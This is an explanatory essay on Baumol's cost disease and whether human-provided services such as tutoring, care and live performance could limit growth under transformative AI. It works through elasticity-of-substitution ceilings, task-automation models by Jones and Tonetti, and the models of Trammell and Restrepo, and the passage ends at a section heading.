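# Baumol's cost disease, transformative AI and services valued for being human

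## What is the Baumol effect, and why is it raised against transformative AI?

The Baumol effect, or cost disease, is the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity (output per hour of work) grows slowly, as wages there keep pace with wages in faster-growing parts of the economy. It is named after the American economist William Baumol, who developed the idea in the 1960s, first for orchestras and theatres and then for whole economies. Factory workers produce far more in an hour than their great-grandparents did, while a violinist plays about as much music in an evening as ever. The violinist's pay still has to rise, or few people would play for a living, so concert tickets become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

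Economists use the Baumol effect to explain why health care and education take a growing share of household budgets while televisions get cheaper. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence, arguing that if AI makes some work much more productive and leaves the rest unchanged, most spending could go to the unchanged work and hold back growth. One version of this argument concerns tutoring, care, live performance and other services that people may want from a human even when a machine could provide them.

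### The string quartet

Baumol and his Princeton colleague William Bowen wanted to know why performing arts organisations kept losing money. They published a short article on the question in 1965 and a book, *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, in 1966. Time magazine's coverage of the study listed popular explanations such as bungling managers, overstaffing by the stage unions and overpaid stars. Baumol and Bowen thought these were peripheral and blamed the technology of live performance. In a passage quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they observed that a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players, and so three hours of labour, and that nobody had found a way to reduce that much. A quartet therefore can't offset higher wages as a car maker can, by using fewer hours of labour for each car.

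### Baumol's two-sector model

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) extended the point to the whole economy. He divided economic activities into a progressive sector, where output per hour grows steadily, and a stagnant one, where it rises only occasionally. He held that which sector an activity belongs to depends mainly on the role labour plays in it. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours without buyers noticing. In teaching or live music, Baumol wrote, labour is "an end in itself", and people judge quality partly by the amount of labour they receive. He acknowledged that the difference is one of degree.

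In the model, the stagnant sector produces Y₁ = aL₁ and the progressive sector produces Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ, where L₁ and L₂ are the labour in each, a and b are constants, and r is the progressive sector's rate of productivity growth. Baumol ignored all costs except labour. He assumed that both sectors pay the same hourly wage, since workers can move between them, and that this wage grows at the rate r. The cost of one unit is the wage divided by output per hour. Unit cost therefore stays constant in the progressive sector, where productivity rises as fast as the wage, but grows without limit in the stagnant sector, where productivity is constant.

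Suppose an economy has 50 tutors and 50 shirtmakers. Each tutor gives one lesson an hour, each shirtmaker makes one shirt an hour, and all of them earn 10 dollars an hour, so a lesson and a shirt both cost 10 dollars. Then a new machine lets each shirtmaker make two shirts an hour. The shirtmakers' wage rises to 20 dollars, and the tutors' wage must rise to match, or the tutors will leave to make shirts. A shirt still costs 10 dollars, but a lesson now costs 20.

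What happens to spending depends on the buyers. If they insist on one lesson for every shirt, the economy needs twice as many tutors as shirtmakers, about 67 against 33. Lessons then take two thirds of all spending, up from half. Output of each good rises by only a third, although productivity in half the economy has doubled. Further progress in shirtmaking has less and less effect:

| Shirts per worker per hour | Price of a lesson, in shirts | Hourly output of each good | Lessons' share of workers and of spending |
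|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 67 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99% |

Baumol derived the general result that when the two outputs keep a fixed ratio, the economy's growth rate equals r multiplied by the fraction of workers still in the progressive sector. As that fraction shrinks towards zero, so does the growth rate.

Lessons take a growing share of spending in the table mainly because buyers keep to a fixed ratio of lessons to shirts. Economists measure how readily buyers depart from such a ratio by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of quantities bought changes when the ratio of prices changes by 1 per cent. In the table it is zero. If it were 1, buyers would respond to the first doubling by taking 50 lessons and 100 shirts, and lessons would keep exactly half of spending. If it were 2, the share going to lessons would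 fall to a third. The good that has become relatively scarce takes a growing share only when the elasticity is below 1.

Demand depends on income as well as price. The income elasticity of a good is the percentage change in demand for it when income rises by 1 per cent. If it is above 1, the good's share of the budget grows as people get richer. Baumol thought that higher education had a high income elasticity and buyers who tolerated rising prices, and he expected it to absorb ever more of national income. He expected other stagnant services to decline. Great houses with large staffs had almost disappeared by 1967, made-to-measure clothes had become a luxury trade, and he thought amateurs would take over much of the theatre. So his model does not imply that every labour-intensive service ends up with a large share of the economy, because some lose their customers.

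### Tests on industry data

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested the predictions on US industry data for 1948 to 2001. Prices clearly rose faster in the stagnant industries. Their real output fell relative to the rest, so American buyers, unlike the buyers in the table, did not buy in fixed proportions. But the stagnant industries' share of the economy grew, and this shift tended to lower overall productivity growth.

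Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, in *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026), give Nordhaus's estimate of the drag on growth as slightly more than half a percentage point a year. They ran similar tests on European countries for 1995 to 2020 and again found that prices rose faster where productivity lagged, but they found no drag on growth. Industries with fast productivity growth gained share in money terms as well as in volume, and recalculating productivity growth with each industry's weight frozen at its 1995 level barely changed the result. However, industry shares moved little in Europe over those years, so the period is a weak test of an effect that works through changing shares. Duernecker looked at Europe from the 1970s on and found that the move into services had strongly reduced productivity growth in most countries.

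In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) used US data that allow for differences in workers' skills. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for, grew by 0.57 per cent a year between 1949 and 2019. They calculated that it would have grown by 0.81 per cent a year had the mix of industries stayed the same. They expect a smaller drag in future because their estimates imply that households readily switch from services with slow productivity growth to those with faster growth.

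The effect on prices is about as well established as anything in this field. The effect on growth is less certain, and where economists have found it, it is a fraction of a percentage point a year. But those estimates come from decades when the gap in productivity growth between fast and slow industries was ordinary, and AI could make that gap far wider.

### The objection to transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and economists usually measure the change by a large and lasting rise in growth. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets the threshold at total factor productivity growing at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). With the American average of 0.57 per cent, that would mean growth of roughly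 1.7 to 2.9 per cent a year.

Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, made the best-known case that this is unlikely in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). They observe that trend growth in income per head in the world's leading economy has never passed 3 per cent a year, even with steam, electricity and the internet. They explain this with Baumol's idea that when productivity grows unevenly, the weakest sector may limit overall growth. They imagine an economy that writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. AI speeds up the writing, but think-pieces can't replace buildings, so construction becomes relatively more valuable and its slower growth limits the gains. Writing a hundred times faster might only double the size of the economy. In the last row of the table,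 output likewise nearly doubles, from 50 to 99. Ramani and Wang add in a footnote that the exact figure depends on the price and income elasticities of demand for both goods.

They apply the same reasoning to research. If AI summarises scientific papers instantly but people must still pipette the fluids, pipetting limits how fast new papers appear. Economists call an input a bottleneck or weak link if it is so hard to replace that its scarcity limits total output, however plentiful everything else becomes. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones to how seriously each side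 takes bottlenecks. Not all economists expect the constraint to be severe, however. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected AI's effects across 65 US industries and found the Baumol effect small, provided that buyers substitute easily enough between industries' products or that labour and capital can move freely.

Near the end of their essay, Ramani and Wang argue that much of what people pay for is social, and that people may value what other people produce precisely because it is scarce. As long as AI's output cannot substitute for such work, they argue, the work will earn a growing "human premium" and slow growth as Baumol's services do. The human premium is the extra amount a buyer will pay because a person rather than a machine made or provided something. Better robots would answer the point about construction, but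 they would not obviously answer this one.

### Growth, spending and wages

Ramani and Wang's conclusion is about the growth of total output, not the share of spending that goes to human services or the labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital and land. These three quantities can move quite differently.

Coey (2025) describes an economy that produces houses and computer code, in which only code gets easier to produce. Statisticians commonly calculate economic growth by weighting each sector's growth by its share of spending. If the elasticity of substitution between houses and code is below 1, code becomes so cheap that its share of spending approaches zero. Growth in code then gets almost no weight, so measured growth fades even as code becomes extremely abundant. Coey concludes that growth can stagnate even though people are massively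 richer than before. That is right, but how much richer they are depends on the elasticity. The buyers in the table, who will not substitute at all, never get more than twice what they started with.

Growth and the labour share can move in opposite directions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, low enough for bottlenecks to matter. Output growth still reaches 15 per cent a year, while the labour share drops from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages outside the cognitive occupations end up 34 per cent higher than they would have been without AI, so a falling labour share need not mean falling pay for everyone. The scenario is an illustration, with no probability attached.

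Only part of the spending on human services goes to wages. In Baumol's model, labour is the only cost, so every dollar spent on lessons goes to a tutor. A real tutoring company also pays rent, buys software and pays its shareholders. If half of a country's spending went to human services and tutors and carers received 60 cents of each dollar, their wages would come to 30 per cent of total spending. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a starker result from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which the labour share approaches zero even though people keep some economic role.

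### Work machines cannot do and work people want from a person

Baumol's stagnant sector contains two kinds of service that looked alike in 1967. Some employ people because no machine can yet do the job. A homeowner with a leaking roof, for example, wants the leak fixed and doesn't particularly care whether a person does it. The others, human-validated services, employ people because the buyer wants a person and would pay less for an identical result from a machine. The economist Alex Imas calls these services "relational", and the economist Philip Trammell calls them "human-intrinsic".

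It is often hard to tell which kind a service is. Baumol offered teaching as a clear case of labour wanted for its own sake, because parents and schools treat small classes as a mark of quality. But small classes may have been the only known way to give each child enough attention. A better test would be to offer a machine tutor that pupils learned from and enjoyed as much as the best human tutor when they did not know which they had. If parents who knew the difference still paid extra for the human, the tutoring would be at least partly human-validated, whereas choosing the cheaper machine would suggest that they had wanted only the instruction.

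Services that are stagnant only because they lack a suitable machine can leave the stagnant sector. Triplett and Bosworth, in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, found that labour productivity growth picked up in fifteen of twenty-two US service industries after 1995, and that the rate for services as a whole matched the economy-wide average. They declared Baumol's disease cured. Given the later estimates of the drag, that was premature as a general verdict, but the pickup after 1995 still counts against any fixed list of services that cannot improve.

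If machines could do every task at least as well as people and more cheaply, roofing would become as progressive as shirtmaking. Its price would fall along with other prices, and it would no longer hold back growth. Only human-validated services could still cause the Baumol effect, because more capable machines would not stop buyers from wanting a person. Coey, who otherwise dismisses arguments from cost disease, accepts that where buyers want an "authenticity" that only humans can supply, technology by definition cannot produce a perfect substitute.

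An imperfect substitute may still take most of the customers. Baumol noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. A listener may prefer four musicians in the room and still put on a recording most evenings because it costs so little.

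## How much can work that only people do hold back total output?

If some work will always need people, there may be a limit to how far total output can rise, however capable machines become. The limit depends mainly on the share of spending that goes to the human work at the start, s, and the elasticity of substitution between that work and everything else, σ (sigma). In the example of the tutors and shirtmakers, σ was zero because buyers insisted on one lesson for every shirt. In most models of AI and growth, σ is between zero and 1.

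### The ceiling on output

Economists usually work with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which σ stays the same whatever the quantities. Call the human input H, everything else M and total output Y, and measure each as a multiple of its starting level, so that all three begin at 1. When σ is below 1,

Y = [sH^(−θ) + (1 − s)M^(−θ)]^(−1/θ), where θ = (1 − σ)/σ.

If H stays at 1 while machines increase M without limit, M^(−θ) shrinks towards zero because θ is positive, and only the human term is left. Output then approaches s^(−1/θ), or equivalently s^(−σ/(1−σ)).

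The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because θ is then 1 and the equation becomes 1/Y = s/H + (1 − s)/M. Suppose the human input starts with 20 per cent of spending. If everything else becomes ten times as plentiful, output rises to 3.6 times its starting level and the human input's share of spending rises to 71 per cent. If everything else becomes a hundred times as plentiful, output rises to 4.8 times its starting level and the share rises to 96 per cent. Output can never reach five times its starting level, however plentiful everything else becomes.

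The table gives the ceiling, as a multiple of starting output, for other values.

| Human input's starting share of spending | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 5 | 625 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 100 | 100 million |

A modest change in σ affects the ceiling on output more than a large change in s. With a starting share of 20 per cent, output can't double if σ is 0.25, but if σ is 0.8 the ceiling is so high that it barely limits output.

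When σ = 1, output has no ceiling. The function becomes Y = H^s × M^(1−s), so with a human share of 20 per cent, a thousandfold rise in everything else raises output about 250-fold, and further rises keep adding to it. When σ is above 1, output could keep growing even if the human input disappeared.

The table assumes that the hours people put into the human work stay fixed. In the tutoring example, where σ is zero, the formula gives a ceiling of 1, meaning no growth, yet output nearly doubled because shirtmakers became tutors. When people move into the work that machines can't do, the ceiling rises in proportion to the total hours spent on that work. If wages make up 60 per cent of spending, the human input takes 20 per cent, all of it wages, and everyone earns the same, then a third of workers supply the human input. If all the others eventually join them, hours spent on the human work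 triple, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling rises from 5 to 15 times starting output.

### When machines take over tasks one by one

The formula treats the boundary between human and machine work as fixed. Aghion, Jones and Jones let it move in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, many tasks combine to produce total output, with σ below 1. Machines do a fraction of the tasks that rises over time, and people do the rest.

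Each newly automated task then raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. But as machines accumulate, their output gets cheaper, and with σ below 1 buyers don't increase their purchases enough to offset the lower price, so the share going to tasks already automated falls. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate and the owners' share levels off at about a third of all income, so people still earn about two thirds from their work even as the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero.

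Output has no ceiling in that simulation, even though σ is below 1, because a fixed number of workers move into fewer and fewer tasks. Each remaining task gets more labour and so constrains output less. Output would have a permanent ceiling only if machines never took over some group of tasks.

Aghion and his co-authors applied the same reasoning to research. If machines take over part of research once and then stop, the economy ends up richer, but in the standard case its long-run growth rate doesn't change, because researchers are still the scarce input. If machines keep taking over research tasks, long-run growth is faster. If they take over all of them, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that physics rules this out, so realistically, growth would look explosive only until land, energy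 or some other input ran short.

When σ is below 1, Aghion and colleagues get an explosion only when machines can do every task. When σ equals 1, an explosion can happen even if machines do only half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough.

### What past automation shows

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford apply a model of this kind to American data. Each task in the model can be done by a person or by a machine, and firms switch to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do.

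They estimate that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, machines' productivity at a task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Machines and other capital received about 35 per cent of income, so this faster growth contributed about 1.3 points a year (35 per cent of 3.6). That is slightly more than all the growth in total factor productivity, which averaged 1.2 per cent a year, so everything else, including people getting better at their tasks, contributed roughly nothing.

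They then asked what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for a new task. At least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and making those tasks even cheaper would have added little to output. In fact, capital's share rose to 42 per cent. The losses for single industries are smaller, partly because the data start later. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated half of productivity growth in retailing and a fifth in the computer industry.

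To do this, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No statistical agency collects that data, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry that a person could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then had it estimate how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals, and took a simple average across tasks. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, and recently they have been taking over a little under 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

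Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", which is fair. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead over people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the finding nearly disappears. The finding is less sensitive to σ, which they set at 0.3. The lost growth is at least 57 per cent if σ is 0.1, and it is 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

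### Infinite software

Jones and Tonetti use the ceiling formula to estimate how much GDP would rise if AI did everything that software now does, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so s is about 0.98. GDP would rise by about 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ were 0.3.

They repeat the exercise for all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour income and so a third of GDP. Unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by 50 per cent if it is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, GDP would more than triple. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a gain of 19 per cent, similar to the result at 0.3, from Jones's published essay, where cognitive labour counts for half of all inputs. The formula gives that gain if σ is 0.2.

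These figures are not forecasts of what AI could do to the economy, because the gain depends on how much of the economy has time to adjust. In the cognitive example, nobody changes jobs, and the unchanged two thirds of GDP includes existing buildings and machines as well as physical labour. If firms could also build unlimited equipment, only physical labour, with a third of GDP, would be scarce, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 60 per cent. If the displaced cognitive workers also moved into physical work and doubled its total hours, output would reach 3.2 times its starting level. All three results use the same low σ, but the first suits the first few years and the last suits the long run.

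### Two simulated futures

To study the long run, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which the economy spends part of its output on research. Research produces ideas that improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran the model at two speeds, both with σ at 0.3.

In the slower version, machines improve faster than people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster version, the gap is 9.5 points a year everywhere, as it has been in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need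 people.

These results come from a March 2026 draft, which includes a warning that the numbers may change. They have already changed in Jones's slides from May, which show growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in the faster version. The dates shouldn't be taken literally, because the faster simulation in the March draft starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about double the actual American trend. Its result is better described as an explosion after roughly forty years.

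Jones and Tonetti also compared two long-run outcomes. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes even in the slower version, though Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk on an earlier draft, puts that about two centuries away. In the slower version, the two growth paths look the same for the first 75 years, so work that only people can ever do makes almost no difference to growth over that period in this model. The much larger body of work that machines haven't yet taken over holds growth back.

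### Why the slow simulation is slow

In both simulations the feedback from automation to ideas and back to automation comes down to one number. When the human fraction of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes if the number is above 1. It is roughly

(people's own productivity growth + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of output.

With the slower version's figures, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. With the faster version's automation rate of 4 per cent, it is about 2. The difference between growth of 2.5 per cent in 2075 and an explosion by 2060 therefore comes from the speed of automation alone. But σ matters too, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 in the slower version increases the number to 1.3, which means an eventual explosion at the historical pace of automation.

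Coey was replying to Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, in which output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040. He thinks the model is a reasonable account of the past but that nothing in it is specific to AI, and he lists several features he would add. In the model, new ideas improve all machines alike, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever was holding production back. The model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI can't speed up AI research in particular. It bases a fixed level of research productivity on more than 40 years of data, although AI may make it easier to find and combine earlier results. It has no "digital workers" that multiply as companies invest in them. Finally, people and machines never work together on the same task.

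Most of these changes would make machines take over tasks sooner without changing the limit on output set by tasks they can never do. Only the last would raise that limit. If AI lets a nurse look after twice as many patients equally well, H doubles even though a human still does the job, and the limit doubles too. This wouldn't help when the buyer is paying for the nurse's undivided time. Coey offers the list as suggestions, quoting the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and nobody yet knows how much each change would add.

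The blogger known as Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger says around 2030, and reads Jones's slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later. The blogger considers past automation a poor guide because each earlier machine did one job, while current AI systems carry what they learn from one task to another, and because Jones and Tonetti's data stop between 2017 and 2023. That is a good reason to doubt the historical rate of automation as a guide. But the blogger also argues that σ "ceases to matter" once people are no longer the weak link, which doesn't follow. If energy became the scarce input, as the same post expects, the ceiling formula would apply to energy's share of spending instead.

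Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor is a new way to till the soil. They do this because when σ is below 1, every extra task is another potential weak link, and adding tasks can lower output. But Coey (2025) argues that innovation changes substitutability itself, because when one sector becomes very productive, it becomes very profitable to make its products substitute for those of the lagging sector, as recordings did for live music.

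### How large is σ?

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on research into how readily firms as a whole replace labour with capital. They cite a review by Gechert and colleagues, which finds an average of 0.3 across many studies, and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks machines already do and also automate more tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, so the elasticity between tasks alone should be lower.

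Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in private business has dropped to 3.0 per cent, after rising from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s. If σ is below 1, one would expect the share to fall as computers get cheaper. The earlier rise fits too, if computers were taking over new tasks quickly in those years. But computers are one input with a small share, and this evidence can't establish whether σ is 0.3, where the ceiling table shows a tight constraint, or 0.7, where it shows a loose one.

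Other economists choose higher values. Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, use 0.5, which they trace to an estimate by Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. They add that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and above 1 output has no ceiling. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses Barnett's attempt to infer σ between remote and in-person tasks from the shift to remote work during the pandemic, which gave values from 0.5 to 10. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 3 at the low end of that range and 300 at the high end. However, the pandemic mostly showed that people could do the same meeting or lesson over a screen, whereas σ here measures how well more remote work can make up for less nursing or building.

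σ does not have to be constant either. *AI and Scale (2026)* models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train an AI system for a task before they can run it cheaply. In its application to computer vision, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below 1 as adoption spreads. This matters because the ceiling depends on how well machine output replaces human work when machine output is almost unlimited, while all the estimates come from much smaller changes in relative prices than that would cause.

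### Tasks and things people buy

Everything so far concerns tasks in production. For tutoring, care and live performance, the relevant σ often describes the buyer's choice between a person's service and other things. The same mathematics applies because, as Trammell and Korinek note, a consumer can be treated as a factory that turns goods into well-being. But there is no reason for σ to have the same value in both cases.

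Tasks within a production process tend to be complements because the product fails if one is missing. A hospital can't make up for a missing anaesthetist with more accountants. Consumers can substitute more easily. A person who finds concerts too expensive can watch films or go hiking instead, and may enjoy the year about as much.

How freely people switch between goods depends on how broad the categories are. Trammell and Korinek give two examples. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, and people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was much scarcer. Factory-made goods are a good substitute for handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their income on them as they became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution. Income complicates the food example, because richer people spend a smaller share on food even when prices don't change. Among the American industries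 Nordhaus studied, the slow-growing ones fell behind in real output but gained share in spending. This suggests a σ between zero and 1 for broad industries, although here too rising incomes may explain part of the pattern.

Handmade goods are the closer parallel to human-validated services, since buyers choose between a human version and a machine version of roughly the same thing. If human tutors and AI tutors are like handmade and factory-made cloth, σ between them is above 1 and tutoring can't limit output. If people want a tutor for companionship or recognition that nothing else provides, σ could be well below 1. Estimates of σ from factories and offices can't show which case applies.

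### When the ceiling would rule out a transformation

Output can grow very fast before it reaches a ceiling. At 2 per cent a year, output takes 35 years to double and about 116 years to rise tenfold. If human work kept output from ever doubling, AI could add no more than a generation of ordinary growth, and it would be fair to say that the constraint ruled out a transformation. But a ceiling of ten times current output would allow 24 years of growth at 10 per cent a year.

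The next table shows what share of spending must initially go to the human work for it to impose each of these limits. The assumptions are again that wages are 60 per cent of spending, that everyone earns the same and that all workers can eventually move into the human work.

| σ | Starting share that keeps output from doubling | Starting share that keeps output from rising tenfold |
|---|---|---|
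| 0.3 | 43% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 24% |
| 0.8 | impossible | 57% |

If nobody could move into work that only people do, much smaller shares of spending on that work would hold back output as much. At σ = 0.3, a share of only half a per cent would keep output below ten times its current level, and a share of 20 per cent would keep it from doubling. Retraining takes years and some people will never make good carers or performers, so the actual limit lies between the two cases, and gets closer to the table's figures over longer periods.

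So work that machines can never take over would rule out a transformation in the long run only if it started with about two fifths of all spending and σ were about as low as Jones and Tonetti assume. Work that machines can't do today may well have that large a share, but it shrinks as machines improve, and in their model it delays fast growth without preventing it. Human-validated services wouldn't shrink for that reason, but to rule out a transformation they would already have to be a very large part of the economy, and buyers would have to find almost everything else a poor replacement for them. With a smaller share, or with σ nearer to 1, they would cap output at many times today's level.

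## Does it matter whether people are needed for production or only wanted by the buyer?

In the models behind the ceiling formula, total output is a single good that people can either consume or turn into new machines. A shortage of human work therefore slows both consumption and machine-building. This assumption is reasonable where production needs people. If only people could repair power stations, a shortage of repairers would mean less electricity for both homes and robot factories. But a parent who insists on a human tutor doesn't slow down a robot factory or a laboratory.

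### Machines that build machines

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, replaces the single good with two equations, one for consumption and one for capital:

Cₜ = u((1 − s)Kₜ, L)

Kₜ₊₁ − Kₜ = sAKₜ − δKₜ

K is the stock of capital, which is easiest to picture as robots, and L is human labour. A fraction s of the robots build more robots. Each year, each of these builds A robots, and a fraction δ of the whole stock wears out. The remaining robots serve consumers, and the function u describes how consumers combine the robots' output with human services. Human labour appears only in the consumption equation.

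Suppose half the robots build robots, each of these builds one a year, and a tenth of the total stock wears out each year. The stock then grows by 40 per cent a year (0.5 × 1 − 0.1), and after twenty years it is more than 800 times as large. Consumers' tastes don't affect this growth. If human services start with 20 per cent of spending and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, consumption never reaches five times its starting level, but the stock of robots keeps growing. In a single-good model with the same numbers, new machines are a share of total output, which stops growing, so the stock levels off once that share is only enough to replace the machines that wear out.

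An older model has the same structure. Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, studied an economy where consumer goods require land, which nobody can accumulate, and capital goods do not. Growth could continue forever if there was a "core" of capital goods that used no land, directly or indirectly. The amount of land affected how much people consumed but not how fast their consumption grew. That last result depends on Rebelo's assumption that σ equals 1, and with a lower σ consumption would level off. The result for capital goods holds either way.

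The words "or indirectly" make the condition hard to meet. If robot makers needed steel from mines that only people could run, labour would again appear in the capital equation. Buyers' tastes would have the same effect only if people cared who had made the parts inside the machines that made their goods, which Trammell finds implausible. A law could have this effect more easily. If regulators required a human engineer to approve every new power station, people would be necessary in production whatever consumers wanted.

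Trammell takes s as given, but consumers close to their ceiling gain almost nothing from another robot and might stop paying for more. The equations show that the stock of machines can keep growing, but someone must still have a reason to build them. Trammell lists several purposes that people may not tire of, including extra years of life and military strength, which matters relative to what rivals have.

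### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides the economy into many kinds of work. The amount done of each kind is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the computing power (compute) devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge that makes α finite for every kind of work, and he assumes that compute grows without limit. Where the work is physical, Q includes the energy that machines use.

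Work is a bottleneck in this model if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also does. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, advancing science and national security. Other work is supplementary, meaning output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. He suggests that arts and crafts, literature and hospitality are supplementary, and that academic economics may be too. In a July 2025 draft, he called supplementary work "accessory work".

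All bottleneck work is eventually automated. Suppose AI does some of the bottleneck work and people do the rest. As compute grows, AI's part expands, but the human part can't because the number of workers is fixed. An additional hour of the human work therefore becomes more and more valuable. Replacing that hour takes a finite amount of compute, so it eventually becomes worthwhile to move compute from other uses to replace it. This argument applies to every bottleneck, however much compute it takes to automate.

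After that, people and computers no longer depend on each other. If we ignore supplementary work, output is proportional to total compute plus the compute it would take to replace every worker. The second amount is fixed, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does the research, output grows faster than compute, because better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, but growth is explosive only if compute growth is too. For example, when compute grows by 20 per cent a year and ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in Restrepo's notation), output grows by 30 per cent a year.

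Wages stay positive because compute always has another use. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to replace an hour of a surveyor's work, and each unit could produce 5 dollars' worth of something else. The surveyor then earns 50 dollars an hour. If the economy later has a thousand times as much compute, the surveyor still earns 50 dollars an hour but output is far larger, so the labour share tends to zero. People doing supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would replace them.

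The limit may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Even at the low figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of today's computers. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make all human brains together negligible, but his model assumes that compute grows and does not explain where it comes from. In *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that annual gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013.

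Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Otherwise, some of them could raise total output by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce, which can't happen in an economy that is already efficient. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI firms for land or energy. Thompson and colleagues add that his starting point is an economy with no automation, so the result doesn't show that workers would gain compared with today.

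### What the model assumes about the human touch

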